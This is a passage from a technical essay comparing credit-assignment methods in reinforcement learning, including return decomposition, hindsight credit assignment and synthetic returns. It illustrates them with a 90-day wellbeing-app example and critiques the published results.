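### Must the contributions add up?

Several later methods drop the sequence model and fit a reward for each step directly. The simplest is least-squares decomposition, which looks for a reward function $r_\theta$ whose sum over the trajectory matches the final outcome $R(\tau)$:

$$L(\theta) = E\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_t r_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This assumes additivity: the outcome is a sum of separate contributions from each step. Suppose the day-10 suggestion is to join a choir, the day-40 suggestion is to go to a rehearsal, and only users who receive both benefit, reporting 6.4 on average instead of 6.0. If the reward function uses only the day and that day's action, the best fit assigns 0.2 points to each suggestion. It predicts 6.3 for users who received both (the truth is 6.4) and 6.1 for users who received only one (the truth is 6.0). If the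 app then stopped sending the day-40 suggestion, the fitted reward function would still assign 0.2 points to the choir suggestion, even though it would no longer help.

RUDDER can represent this case because its predictions depend on the whole record so far. The reward for day 10 is +0.1 or −0.1, as before. The reward for day 40 is +0.2 or −0.2 for users who received the choir suggestion, and zero for everyone else. These rewards would also become wrong if the app stopped sending the day-40 suggestion, so the LSTM has to keep learning.

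Adding the record of past suggestions to the state would let least squares fit the choir example exactly. But one exact fit is a reward function that is zero for the first 89 days and equals the whole expected report on day 90, which assigns no credit to day 10. So additivity is a strong assumption if the state contains little, but it hardly constrains the reward function once the state includes the full history.

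Uniform redistribution needs no learned model. It gives every step an equal share of the outcome, then averages the shares over all trajectories containing the same state and action. In the original example, sending on day 10 would receive an average of 6.2/90 and withholding 6.0/90, while on day 50 both would receive 6.1/90. Only the averaging distinguishes between actions, so this is the Monte Carlo comparison with every value divided by 90, and the noise is just as large relative to the effect. It also resembles the equal division of credit that Minsky thought would work only for nearly independent decisions.

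Randomised return decomposition lies between these two. It fits the outcome using a random sample of steps, scaled up to account for the rest, which reduces the computation needed for long trajectories. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, note that this adds a penalty on the variance of the step rewards, which pulls them towards equal shares. That seems reasonable for a walking robot, whose steps all contribute similar amounts. In the app, only one of the 90 days contributes to the outcome, so the penalty would push the estimates away from the correct answer.

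Difference-based decomposition relaxes additivity. In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) cut each trajectory in two at a random point and train a network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the outcome. Each part's score can be any function of the sequence within it. A step's reward is the change in the first part's score when that step is added, and a second network averages these changes into a reward that depends only on the current state and action. In the choir example, the network can exactly capture the joint effect of the two suggestions when both fall on the same side of the cut, but not when the cut separates them.

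| Method | What a step receives | What it assumes about additivity |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | The change in the predicted outcome | The derivation adds up contributions from pairs of consecutive steps, but the LSTM can represent interactions |
| Least squares | A fitted reward | The outcome is a sum of step rewards |
| Uniform | An equal share of the outcome, averaged over trajectories | Steps contribute nearly independently |
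| Randomised | A reward fitted to random samples of steps | The outcome is a sum, and a sample of steps can stand for the rest |
| Difference-based | The change in a learned score for the record so far | The scores of the two parts add up |

Lin and colleagues compared their method with RUDDER, uniform redistribution and randomised decomposition on seven simulated robot tasks, with 1,000 steps per episode and five random seeds. Their method beat RUDDER on all seven tasks and the other two methods on most, but it did slightly worse than those two on a task in which a humanoid has to stand up. They also varied the number of cuts on four tasks. One or five cuts worked best, and performance was poor with no cuts or with a cut at every step (which is the same as least squares).

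Xiao and Jiao model each step's reward as a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation depend on the state and action. For each step, the program draws random rewards for the other steps, subtracts them from the outcome and calculates how likely the remainder is under that step's distribution. If every standard deviation is 1 and the program adds no noise, the method reduces to least squares. It learned faster than randomised decomposition on most of six simulated robot tasks, but the researchers did not compare it with any other method.

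Xiao and Jiao attribute the gains to modelling the dependence between steps. However, the algorithm draws the noise for each step independently, so only the total links the steps. The gains were clearest on tasks with highly correlated consecutive rewards, but Xiao and Jiao did not test tasks with little correlation. Estimating uncertainty is appealing for noisy wellbeing reports, but most of that noise may arise when the user answers the questionnaire, which the model does not represent as a step. RUDDER's residual handles this noise more naturally.

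In both sets of robot experiments, the researchers built each delayed outcome by adding up the task's ordinary step rewards, so the outcomes were additive by design. The experiments show that these methods can recover a hidden sum over 1,000 steps, but they didn't test what happens when early actions matter only in combination with later ones. A person's wellbeing probably depends on many such combinations.

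### Redistribution with language models

Reasoning language models also receive delayed rewards, because a program can check only the final answer, which comes after thousands of tokens of reasoning. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) adapts RUDDER to this setting. It splits the reasoning into segments and, after each one, measures the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer and to a reference solution. A segment's share of the reward depends on how much it raises these probabilities. The language model's own probabilities replace the LSTM's predictions, so there is no need to train a separate predictor.

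When used to train a model with 4 billion parameters, the method beat GRPO on four of five mathematics benchmarks. It scored 90.8% to GRPO's 85.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, but 58.3% to GRPO's 60.0% on AIME 2025. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as with GRPO. A smaller experiment used the model's own answers instead of reference answers, and the resulting model beat one trained with GRPO on three of five benchmarks.

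This approach needs a reference solution and a way to check intermediate predictions, and a wellbeing app has neither. Nobody can write down in advance what the correct 90 days would look like. Ielanskyi and colleagues could restart the model from any point in its working and measure how often it reached the right answer, and they found that their credit estimates agreed fairly well with this slower method. A wellbeing app can't run the same check because it can't return a user to day 11 and observe what happens from there many times over.

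General knowledge might replace some of the missing data. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, October 2026) proposed asking a language model to explain each outcome. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads a trajectory and lists the earlier events that plausibly contributed to the outcome, with a weight for each. The program divides the reward among these events in proportion to their weights. It can then divide each event's share among the events that explain it, without changing the total. In one example from Crafter, a survival game, the program first divides a final reward of 4 among collecting wood, making a sword and collecting stone. It then moves part of the reward to placing the table and making the pickaxe that these achievements required.

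On Crafter, the researchers combined the rewards for technology achievements into a single reward at the end. PPO alone stayed close to random play. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the new method scored about twice as high as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model to assign credit. On the harder version of WordCraft, a game about combining objects, it came close to a version given the true recipes, while PPO and LaRe learned little. These are good results for long delays, but language models already contain a lot of information about tasks like making a pickaxe from wood, which may have helped.

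The tests on recommendations are less clear. In one, Corcoll and colleagues took a measure of whether each user came back and divided it among at most five videos the user had watched. They used the resulting shares to weight training examples from KuaiRand, a dataset of short-video viewing. Compared with equal weights, the best prompt improved the model's ability to tell liked videos from skipped ones by about 2 percentage points, but it did not improve the ranking of the top recommendations. LaRe had the largest gains on the ranking measures. A second KuaiRand experiment used an explanation to block recommendations likely to bore a simulated user. A third, on a commercial streaming service, rewarded recommendations for the number of later events that the language model linked to them. Neither of these two experiments divided an observed outcome, so they are not evidence about redistribution.

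In the app, this method could assign credit from the first report, but the credit would mostly reflect the language model's assumptions about what makes people happy. If all 90 suggestions were reminders to phone a friend, nothing in one user's record would distinguish day 10 from the other days. The program also rescales the weights to add up to 1, so if the language model named only one suggestion and gave it a weight of 0.3, that suggestion would receive credit for the whole report, including the part that came from a good night's sleep. RUDDER would leave 2.8 points of a report of 9 unexplained, whereas this method leaves the reward at the end only if the language model finds no plausible cause.

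## Judging past actions by the outcome that followed (hindsight credit assignment)

Return decomposition predicts a user's report from her record, whereas hindsight credit assignment starts from the report and estimates how likely each earlier action was. If the day-10 suggestion makes high reports more common, a user with a high report is more likely than the average user to have received it. The size of that difference determines the suggestion's credit.

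*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney et al., 2019) introduced the method to address four problems. Earlier sections covered three of them: Monte Carlo returns are noisy, bootstrapping introduces errors when the state is incomplete, and eligibility traces rely on recency. The fourth is that most methods learn about an action only from trajectories that contain it. A hindsight model can also learn a suggestion's value from the reports of people who never received it.

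### The hindsight distributions and Bayes' rule

The method uses one of two probabilities:

$$h_k(a \mid s, s') = P(a_t = a \mid s_t = s,\ s_{t+k} = s'), \qquad h_z(a \mid s, z) = P(a_t = a \mid s_t = s,\ G_t = z).$$

The state-conditional hindsight distribution $h_k$ is the probability that the program took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it reached state $s'$ after $k$ steps. The return-conditional distribution $h_z$ uses the return $z$ instead of a later state. Both assume that the program follows its current policy $\pi$. Bayes' rule gives

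$$h_k(a \mid s, s') = \frac{P(s_{t+k} = s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{P(s_{t+k} = s' \mid s)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{h_k(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(s_{t+k} = s' \mid s, a)}{P(s_{t+k} = s' \mid s)}.$$

The ratio on the left is how much more probable the action becomes once we know the later state $s'$. It equals the ratio on the right, which is how much more probable the action makes $s'$. If the action doesn't change the probability of reaching $s'$, both ratios are 1. The left side is usually easier to learn, because a classifier only has to choose among a few actions, while the right side needs a model of every state that might follow.

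The state-conditional form of the advantage is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^\pi(s) + E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k \Big(\frac{h_k(a \mid s, s_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\Big) r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $r^\pi(s)$ is its average under the policy. Whenever the ratio is 1, the reward drops out of the sum and takes its noise with it. The average covers all trajectories from $s$, whichever action the program took.

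In the earlier variation on the app, the suggestion raises the share of users with a habit of seeing friends from 40% to 50%. Mean reports are 7.2 with the habit and 5.2 without it. The hindsight probability of the suggestion is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for users with the habit and 0.5/1.1 = 0.455 for the others. Dividing these by the original probability of 0.5 gives ratios of 1.11 and 0.91. Since 45% of all users have the habit, the advantage of sending is 0.45 × 0.11 × 7.2 − 0.55 × 0.09 × 5.2, which equals the correct value of 0.1 when the ratios are not rounded. As with TD learning, the calculation would miss any effect that did not pass through the habit.

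The return-conditional form turns the ratio upside down and averages only over trajectories in which the program took action $a$:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = E_\pi\Big[\Big(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h_z(a \mid s, G_t)}\Big) G_t \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big].$$

The bracket is positive if the action made the return more likely, negative if it made the return less likely, and zero if it made no difference.

### The two algorithms

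In the state-conditional algorithm, the program collects trajectories and trains a classifier to predict, from every pair of an earlier and a later state, which action it took in the earlier one. It also fits a value function and a model of immediate rewards. Then, for every action available in each state, including those it did not take, it multiplies each later reward by that action's ratio and adds up the results. If the trajectory breaks off early, the program adds the value of the last state, multiplied by the same kind of ratio. It then shifts the policy towards the actions with higher totals. A variant drops $k$, so one classifier covers every delay.

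The return-conditional algorithm is shorter. The classifier predicts the action from the state and the return, and the program multiplies the return by $1 - \pi/h_z$ and uses the result in the policy gradient. It needs no value function, because $(\pi/h_z)\,G_t$ acts as the baseline. This baseline rises and falls with the return, so it can cancel much of the noise. A baseline that depends on the return normally biases the gradient, but Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that this one does not if $h_z$ is exact.

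### Day 10 in hindsight

In the original example, we count a report of 7 or more as high and assume that reports are normally distributed (ignoring the limits of the 0–10 scale). The table gives the hindsight probabilities for the day-10 suggestion, which the policy sends with probability 0.5.

| Report | Chance with the suggestion | Chance without it | Hindsight probability of the suggestion | Ratio to the policy |
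|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.345 | 0.309 | 0.528 | 1.055 |
| Below 7 | 0.655 | 0.691 | 0.487 | 0.973 |

If the program counts a high report as a return of 1 and any other as 0, the advantage of sending is (1 − 0.5/0.528) × 0.345, or 0.018. This is correct, since sending raises the chance of a high report by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 32.7% to 34.5%.

With exact probabilities, the method would work very well. If the program used the full report instead of a cut-off, the credit for sending on day 10 would average 0.1 across recipients, with a standard deviation of about 0.34, compared with 2 for the return minus a baseline. The other 89 suggestions would have a ratio of exactly 1, so they would receive no credit, whatever the user reported.

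However, the program has to learn the probabilities from the same reports. With 1,000 users, about 327 reports will be high, and the share of those users who received the day-10 suggestion should be 0.528, give or take 0.028. For a useless day, the share should be 0.5, with the same margin. A calibration error of three percentage points could therefore hide the day-10 effect, or give a useless day as much credit as day 10 should get.

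Using the full report helps, but it does no better than directly comparing mean reports. A logistic regression that predicts the day-10 coin flip from the report has a true slope of 0.05 per point, with a standard error of about 0.032 for 1,000 users. The slope is therefore 1.6 times its standard error, the same ratio as for the 0.2-point difference in mean reports. Predicting the action from the outcome uses the same correlation as predicting the outcome from the action, so it adds no information about day 10.

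The method also needs a policy that varies its actions. If the app always sent the suggestion, the probability of sending it would be 1 with or without knowledge of the report, so the ratio would always be 1. The ratio is also hard to estimate when the policy rarely varies its actions. Suppose training has raised the probability of sending on day 10 to 0.99. If the app withholds the suggestion from 1% of all users and from 0.90% of those with high reports, the classifier has to detect that small difference. The hindsight distribution also depends on the policy, so the program must keep relearning it as the policy changes. And if the app had sent more suggestions to people who were already low, for reasons missing from the state, the ratio would partly reflect who received them.

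### Results on small test problems

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both algorithms with ordinary policy gradients on three small problems, averaging 100 runs for each.

In the Shortcut task, the program moves along a chain of states and receives a penalty of 1 per step. At each state it can continue along the chain or jump straight to the goal, which gives a reward of 1. The state-conditional method learned to take the shortcut in less time than the alternatives. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, the method also estimated the shortcut's advantage more accurately, because it could learn from trajectories that reached the goal along the chain.

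The Delayed Effect problem is closer to the app. The first choice determines whether the last state is good or bad, but the states in between look the same either way. Ordinary bootstrapping could not learn it. Monte Carlo could, but adding noise to the intermediate rewards lowered its performance. The state-conditional method performed best under this noise, while the return-conditional method did about as well as Monte Carlo because it had to model the noise in the return.

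This result is less encouraging for wellbeing than it looks. The noise in Delayed Effect comes from rewards in the middle states, which the first choice does not influence, so their ratio is 1 and they drop out. In the app, all the noise is in the day-90 report, the one reward the method has to keep. With bootstrapping, the method worked because the hindsight model learned faster than the policy, which happened to push the policy the right way. Harutyunyan and colleagues note in an appendix that a perfect hindsight model would have been uninformative in the middle states.

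In the Ambiguous Bandit task, which has no delay, each of two actions usually leads to a different state. The two states' rewards have means of 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Both hindsight methods beat policy gradients, but when the program couldn't see which state it had reached, only the return-conditional method still beat them. The gap between the two means is two thirds of a standard deviation, while the day-10 effect is a tenth of one. The return-conditional method sorts returns into bins, and its performance was sensitive to the number of bins.

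### Making the method work with neural networks

Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a direct translation of the state-conditional method to neural networks barely learned to play Atari games. They blamed slow training of the hindsight classifier, high variance, and classifier errors that could make the policy collapse when rewards were negative.

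Their first repair builds the policy into the classifier:

$$h(a \mid s, s') \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(g(a, s, s')\big).$$

The network only has to learn $g$, the adjustment based on the later state. Early in training the adjustment is small and the ratios are close to 1, so actions receive little credit until the data support it. This seems a sensible default for the app, where 89 of the 90 true ratios are 1. Alipov and colleagues also replaced each reward with the TD error, which reduces variance and prevents the collapse in most games. Capping the hindsight probability at three times the policy's probability also helped in some games.

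Alipov and colleagues tested the result on 32 Atari games, with three runs per game, against A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a learned value function. The hindsight method had a better final score in 10 games, about the same in 8 and a worse one in 12, and it learned nothing in the other 2. The classifier gave most of the credit to actions shortly before a reward and almost none to earlier ones. In StarGunner, A2C did equally well when it ignored everything more than five steps ahead. They point out that actions in Atari games rarely have long-term consequences. They also used stretches of only 32 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the method would handle a delay of 80 days.

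*Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) studies the return-conditional version, where the program divides by a learned probability. If that probability is wrongly close to zero, the ratio becomes extremely large. Limiting the ratio to between 0 and 1 prevents this, but also removes the cases in which an action made the return less likely. In the app, for example, the limit would reduce the inverted ratio for a recipient with a low report from 1.03 to 1.

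Hindsight-DICE avoids the division by fitting a function $\phi(s,a,z)$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,E_h\big[\phi(s,a,z)^2\big] - E_\pi\big[\phi(s,a,z)\big].$$

The first average uses actions from the hindsight distribution and returns that follow each state, while the second uses actions from the policy and returns drawn uniformly. At the minimum, $\phi$ is proportional to $\pi/h_z$ divided by the probability of the return. A separate network predicts that probability, and multiplying $\phi$ by it recovers the ratio $\pi/h_z$.

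In a grid where the program collects diamonds and avoids fires but receives its total score only at the end, Hindsight-DICE quickly reached the maximum score. PPO settled on a worse policy, the direct ratio was very unstable, and limiting the ratio helped only slightly. Velu and colleagues report large gains on three benchmark tasks. But their method fixes how the ratio is calculated, and a wellbeing app's main problem is that the ratio is so close to 1.

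### What to condition on

The later state can contain too much information. In the app, the full state on day 90 includes the record of suggestions, so it shows whether the user received the one on day 10. The hindsight probability is then 1 or 0, and the ratio is 2 or 0. Each user contributes plus or minus her whole report to the estimated advantage of sending, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 6.4, which is no better than Monte Carlo without a baseline.

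Alipov and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the game BeamRider. Three steps before a hit, the classifier gave credit to every action that kept the spaceship where it was. Those actions were unrelated to the hit, but the ship's position was part of the state at that moment.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which estimates whether the program would still have obtained a reward after a different action. It conditions on the reward itself, or on a learned description of the rewarding object, and ignores the rest of the state. In the app, this lowers the ratio for a high report from 2 back to 1.055. With only one report, conditioning on the reward is the same as conditioning on the return, but if users also reported every month, COCOA could assign credit for each report separately. In the researchers'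 tests on small problems designed to test long-term credit assignment, COCOA's gradient estimates had less bias and variance than those of the original method.

Counterfactual credit assignment, which Thomas Mesnard and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead uses hindsight to remove luck. Alipov and colleagues describe it as giving the baseline extra information about what happened later, without letting that information reveal which action the program took. In the earlier example with illnesses and holidays, a baseline that includes these events would halve the unexplained spread in reports. The baseline could not include mood on day 60 if the suggestion improves that mood, because subtracting it would also subtract part of the suggestion's effect. Of all the methods that build on hindsight credit assignment, this one addresses the app's noise most directly, but somebody has to record the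 illnesses and holidays.

### Language models that judge their own steps

A language model may be able to judge its own past actions without a separate classifier. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called HCAPO, in which the model completes a task and is then given the record of what it did, with the successful outcome added to the prompt. HCAPO measures the probability the model now assigns to each action and divides it by the average for all the actions in the record. Actions with a high ratio receive extra credit on top of the equal credit that GRPO gives to every step.

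HCAPO's ratio compares the probabilities of different actions given the outcome, while the ratio in Bayes' rule compares the same action's probability with and without the outcome. An action that the model gives a high probability regardless of the outcome can therefore get a ratio above 1, even though the outcome provides no information about it. Tan and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that an action's ordinary probability is an average over possible outcomes, but they average over steps instead of over outcomes.

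The method still works well in practice. The table below includes its results with a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). It also shortened the average WebShop session from about 7.8 steps to 5.8, and the extra scoring took only 8.3% of training time. On seven question-answering datasets, the gain over GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same state, was negligible. Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% against GiGPO's 47.2%, but the seven scores they list for the method average 47.3%.

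*GraphHCA*, which Zhu, Ren and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids estimating the hindsight distribution. It assumes that a task ends in success or failure and that each action always leads to the same next state. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the probability of eventual success from state $s$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)},$$

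where $s'$ is the state that follows. An action's credit is the logarithm of this ratio. Since $\Phi$ is also the value function when success pays 1, the method ends up close to TD learning and return decomposition, which also assign credit by changes in a prediction. To estimate $\Phi$, the program combines eight attempts at the same task into a graph, merges identical states and works backwards from the outcomes.

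| Method (7-billion-parameter model) | ALFWorld success, HCAPO paper | WebShop success, HCAPO paper | ALFWorld success, GraphHCA paper | WebShop success, GraphHCA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | – | – | 96.9% | 82.4% |

The HCAPO figures are identical in both papers, even on individual subtasks, so Zhu and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the method. The GiGPO figures differ by up to 9 points between the papers, and HCAPO is slightly ahead of GiGPO in one and clearly behind in the other, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from hindsight. The best evidence for GraphHCA is an experiment within a single training setup on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the researchers valued each state by its best observed continuation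 instead of its average one, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

Neither method would transfer easily to the app. A language model that reads a high report and rates the day-10 suggestion would rely on its beliefs about what helps people, like the language model that explained outcomes in the previous section. GraphHCA discounts $\Phi$ by 0.95 per step and raises any value below 0.01 to 0.01. With a high report as success, an 80-day delay reduces $\Phi$ on day 11 to about 0.006 whether or not the user received the suggestion. Both values would be raised to 0.01, so day 10 would get no credit. A developer could change these settings, but GraphHCA also assumes that each action always has the same result, which is harder to fix. Two people in the same recorded state can respond differently to a suggestion, so the change in $\Phi$ would include luck as well as the effect of the action.

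### Luck and contribution

Even an exact hindsight probability would not show which users gave high reports because of the suggestion. If the suggestion adds 0.2 points to everyone's report, about 90% of the recipients who report 7 or more would have done so without it. The other 10% look the same in the data, except that their reports are just above 7.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) build a method around this distinction in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. They require that an action receive credit if and only if it caused the outcome. Credit should also be larger when the alternatives to the action were more probable and, for a given set of alternatives, when the action affected the outcome more.

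Li and colleagues' test case begins with a choice between two branches. On one, the last action decides whether the program wins, and on the other a coin toss decides. Under a random policy, both branches win half the time, so a win gives no information about which branch the program chose. The hindsight ratio is therefore 1 for both choices, and neither gets any credit. Li and colleagues argue that the first choice deserves more credit for a win by skill than for a win by luck. Zero credit is defensible for the current policy, because both branches have the same average return. But once the program learns the right last action, the skill branch becomes the better choice.

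Their solution borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a trajectory with $T$ actions, the credit for action $a_t$ is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z} \frac{|Z|!\,(T - |Z| - 1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{a_t\}) - f(Z)\big],$$

where $Z$ runs over all sets of the other actions. The function $f(Z)$ is the observed return minus the return after the program replaces the actions in $Z$ with fresh draws from a baseline policy. The formula averages the difference that replacing $a_t$ makes over every order in which the program could replace the actions. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting rewards leave the best policy unchanged. In small test problems, they report, their method learned from fewer samples than earlier methods, some of which never converged.

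For an individual, the difficulty is predicting what would have happened after a different action. Suppose a recipient reported 9 after a suggestion. A model that keeps her luck fixed predicts that she would have reported 8.8 without it. Li and colleagues' model draws new luck whenever the state or action differs from what happened, so it predicts 6.0 on average and counts most of her good luck as part of the suggestion's effect. They point out that this choice does not affect which policy is best, and averaging over many users removes the luck. But for this recipient, the estimated effect is 0.2 points with fixed luck and an average of 3.0 with new luck, and one report per user is not enough to tell which is right.

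*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats ratios of policy probabilities as predictive proxies unless researchers have calibrated them against real continuations or interventions. It also shows that when hidden circumstances drive the action, it may be impossible to tell from the data even whether the action helped or hurt. The app's coin flips rule out this problem. Calibrating the ratios would require the same noisy comparison of mean reports that the Monte Carlo method uses.

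## Linking past events directly to later outcomes (synthetic returns)

Synthetic returns link an event directly to its later outcome, skipping the time between them. A program learns which past states predict a later reward, and from then on it receives the predicted reward as soon as one of those states occurs. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) calls the learning step state-associative learning.

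One argument for synthetic returns is that a standard value estimate counts every reward that follows a state, including unrelated ones. In the Key-to-Door test problem, a program can pick up a key, then spends 60 steps collecting apples worth a point each, and finally reaches a door that gives 5 points only if it has the key. The apples add noise to any estimate of the key's value. But having the key predicts the reward at the door, so the program can link those two moments and ignore the apples.

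### The loss and the augmented reward

The program stores every state of the current episode in a memory. At each step it uses that memory to make a prediction $\hat{r}_t$ of the current reward $r_t$, and it trains three networks to minimise the squared error:

$$L = (r_t - \hat{r}_t)^2, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \hat{r}_t = b(s_t) + g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k).$$

The contribution $c(s_k)$ is a number for each past state. The gate $g(s_t)$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the past contributions matter for the current reward. The baseline $b(s_t)$ is the part of the reward that can be predicted from the current state alone, so the contributions only account for the rest.

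The program then replaces the ordinary reward with

$$\tilde{r}_t = \alpha\, c(s_t) + \beta\, r_t,$$

where $c(s_t)$ is the synthetic return and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Because $c$ depends only on the earlier state, the program can calculate it immediately, long before the outcome. Ordinary TD learning then trains the policy on $\tilde{r}_t$. Raposo and colleagues usually keep some of the real reward because TD learning handles short delays well.

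Mixing the two can count the same effect twice. Suppose $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the app's survey comes one step after the day-90 suggestion. If that suggestion raised the report by 0.2 points, it would receive 0.2 in credit for its contribution and another 0.18 from the discounted report. The day-10 suggestion, with the same effect, would receive 0.2 and almost nothing more, so some of the bias towards recent actions would return. Raposo and colleagues found no problem with double counting in their tests, where the delays were long and the discount factors low.

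### Day 10 as a regression coefficient

In the app, let each day's state consist of the day number and whether the app sent a suggestion that day. Rewards are zero before the survey, so the gate should stay closed until then. If it opens fully at the survey, the loss is that of an ordinary linear regression on 90 past events:

$$r_{\text{survey}} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{90} c_k x_k + \text{noise},$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the app sent a suggestion on day $k$ and 0 otherwise. The correct solution is $b = 6.0$, $c_{10} = 0.2$ and zero for every other day. If the program fits the baseline first, the baseline takes the overall mean of 6.1, and the day-10 contribution becomes +0.1 for sending and −0.1 for withholding, which are the advantages. In both versions, sending on day 10 immediately pays 0.2 more than withholding, so even a discount factor of 0.9 does no harm.

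Estimating the coefficient is as hard as directly comparing mean reports, so with 1,000 users the largest coefficient will probably belong to a useless suggestion. The program would then reward that suggestion more than the day-10 suggestion for every user until new reports corrected the regression.

The choice of state also matters. TD learning needs a complete state, but a complete state can prevent synthetic returns from crediting the suggestion. If the state on the survey day includes the record of suggestions, the baseline can predict 6.2 or 6.0 on its own, and $c_{10}$ can be zero. Similarly, in the variation where the suggestion works by getting people to see friends every week, the baseline accounts for the suggestion's whole effect if the survey-day state shows whether the user has this habit.

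If only earlier states show the habit, the loss doesn't determine which of them gets the credit. A user who has the habit on day 11 and keeps it also has it on day 60, so the two days predict the report equally well. If day 60 gets the credit, TD learning still has to carry the reward back 50 days. Raposo and colleagues suggest fitting the earliest state first, then fitting each later state only to what remains. This would give day 10 its full 0.2 before the habit entered the regression, but they left the method for future work.

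### From a short chain to Atari Skiing

Raposo and colleagues added synthetic returns to IMPALA, an established policy-gradient system that collects experience from many copies of a task at once. In the Chain task, the program makes ten moves along a row of 17 positions and gets a reward at the end only if it visited a trigger position seven steps to the right of the start. They set the discount factor to zero for the last transition, which stops TD learning from passing the reward back, so IMPALA alone could not learn the task. With synthetic returns, it solved the task reliably, and the learned contribution was large at the trigger and close to zero elsewhere.

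Catch is a fairer comparison. The program moves a paddle to catch 20 balls that fall one after another, and it receives the total as its reward only at the end. With synthetic returns, it caught all 20 after 60 million steps. IMPALA alone averaged 13 over four runs after 200 million steps. But the final reward in Catch is exactly the number of balls caught, which suits a model that adds up contributions, and no such formula determines a wellbeing report.

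In Key-to-Door, IMPALA learned to collect the apples but not to pick up the key consistently. With synthetic returns it did both, and the contribution rose sharply when the agent picked up the key. Adding synthetic returns made no difference in Pong, an Atari game with short delays.

The best-known result comes from Atari Skiing, where the penalties for all missed gates arrive together at the end. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human baseline in all 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark, but its best run needed 43.5 billion steps to reach human performance in Skiing. IMPALA with synthetic returns needed fewer than 1.5 billion, which Raposo and colleagues describe as a 25-fold improvement. For this game they fitted the baseline first and set $\beta$ to zero, so the policy learned from synthetic returns alone.

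However, the published curves show only the best four of 40 runs in a random search over settings, and the 25-fold figure doesn't count the steps spent on the other 36. Results varied a lot between runs, even within narrow ranges of settings. Pignatelli and colleagues also describe the method as stable only within a narrow range of settings, and note that such methods have no formal guarantee of improving on TD learning.

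Later work also makes Skiing weaker evidence for linking states directly across the delay, because the game evidently doesn't require such links. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) improved Agent57 without synthetic returns and beat the human baseline in Skiing with 721 times fewer frames than the original. Their program still uses value estimates and a version of the λ-return. Among other changes, they modified the network and the way the program scales errors, so the improvement can't be attributed to better traces alone.

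### Separate contributions to one future state

The loss makes two assumptions about how the past affects a reward. The first is that contributions add up, so the regression would fail on the earlier choir example in the same way as least-squares decomposition. Recording the choir suggestion in the day-40 state would again allow an exact fit, but it would not determine how to divide credit between the two days.

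The other assumption is that each past state matters at a single future state. Raposo and colleagues say this holds for many tasks, and *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) calls it limiting but applicable to several. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the method as crediting only one action. That description seems too strict, because the loss adds up contributions from all past states and the program in Catch learned to credit every successful catch. The assumption instead limits how many later rewards an event can affect.

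This suits an app with one final survey, but repeated surveys can reverse the ranking of two suggestions. Suppose users report on days 30, 60 and 90, and two suggestions have lasting effects:

| Suggestion | Effect on day 30 | Effect on day 60 | Effect on day 90 | Total effect | Learned contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Day 70 | None | None | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

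With the gate fully open at all three surveys, the learned contributions fit the reports perfectly. But the program would reward the day-70 suggestion twice as much as the day-10 suggestion, although the day-10 suggestion does more good in total. Benefits that fade at different rates cause another problem, because the gate depends only on the later state and applies equally to all earlier events.

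A developer could avoid this by adding up the three reports and treating the sum as one outcome on day 90, but would lose the information about timing. Raposo and colleagues also describe a more general model, which has a separate weight for each pair of an earlier and a later state and a second network that learns each earlier state's total. They chose the simpler version because their training system worked on short stretches of experience and couldn't easily process a complete episode. An app that collects one record per user over 90 days doesn't have that constraint, although the extra weights would be harder to estimate from noisy reports.

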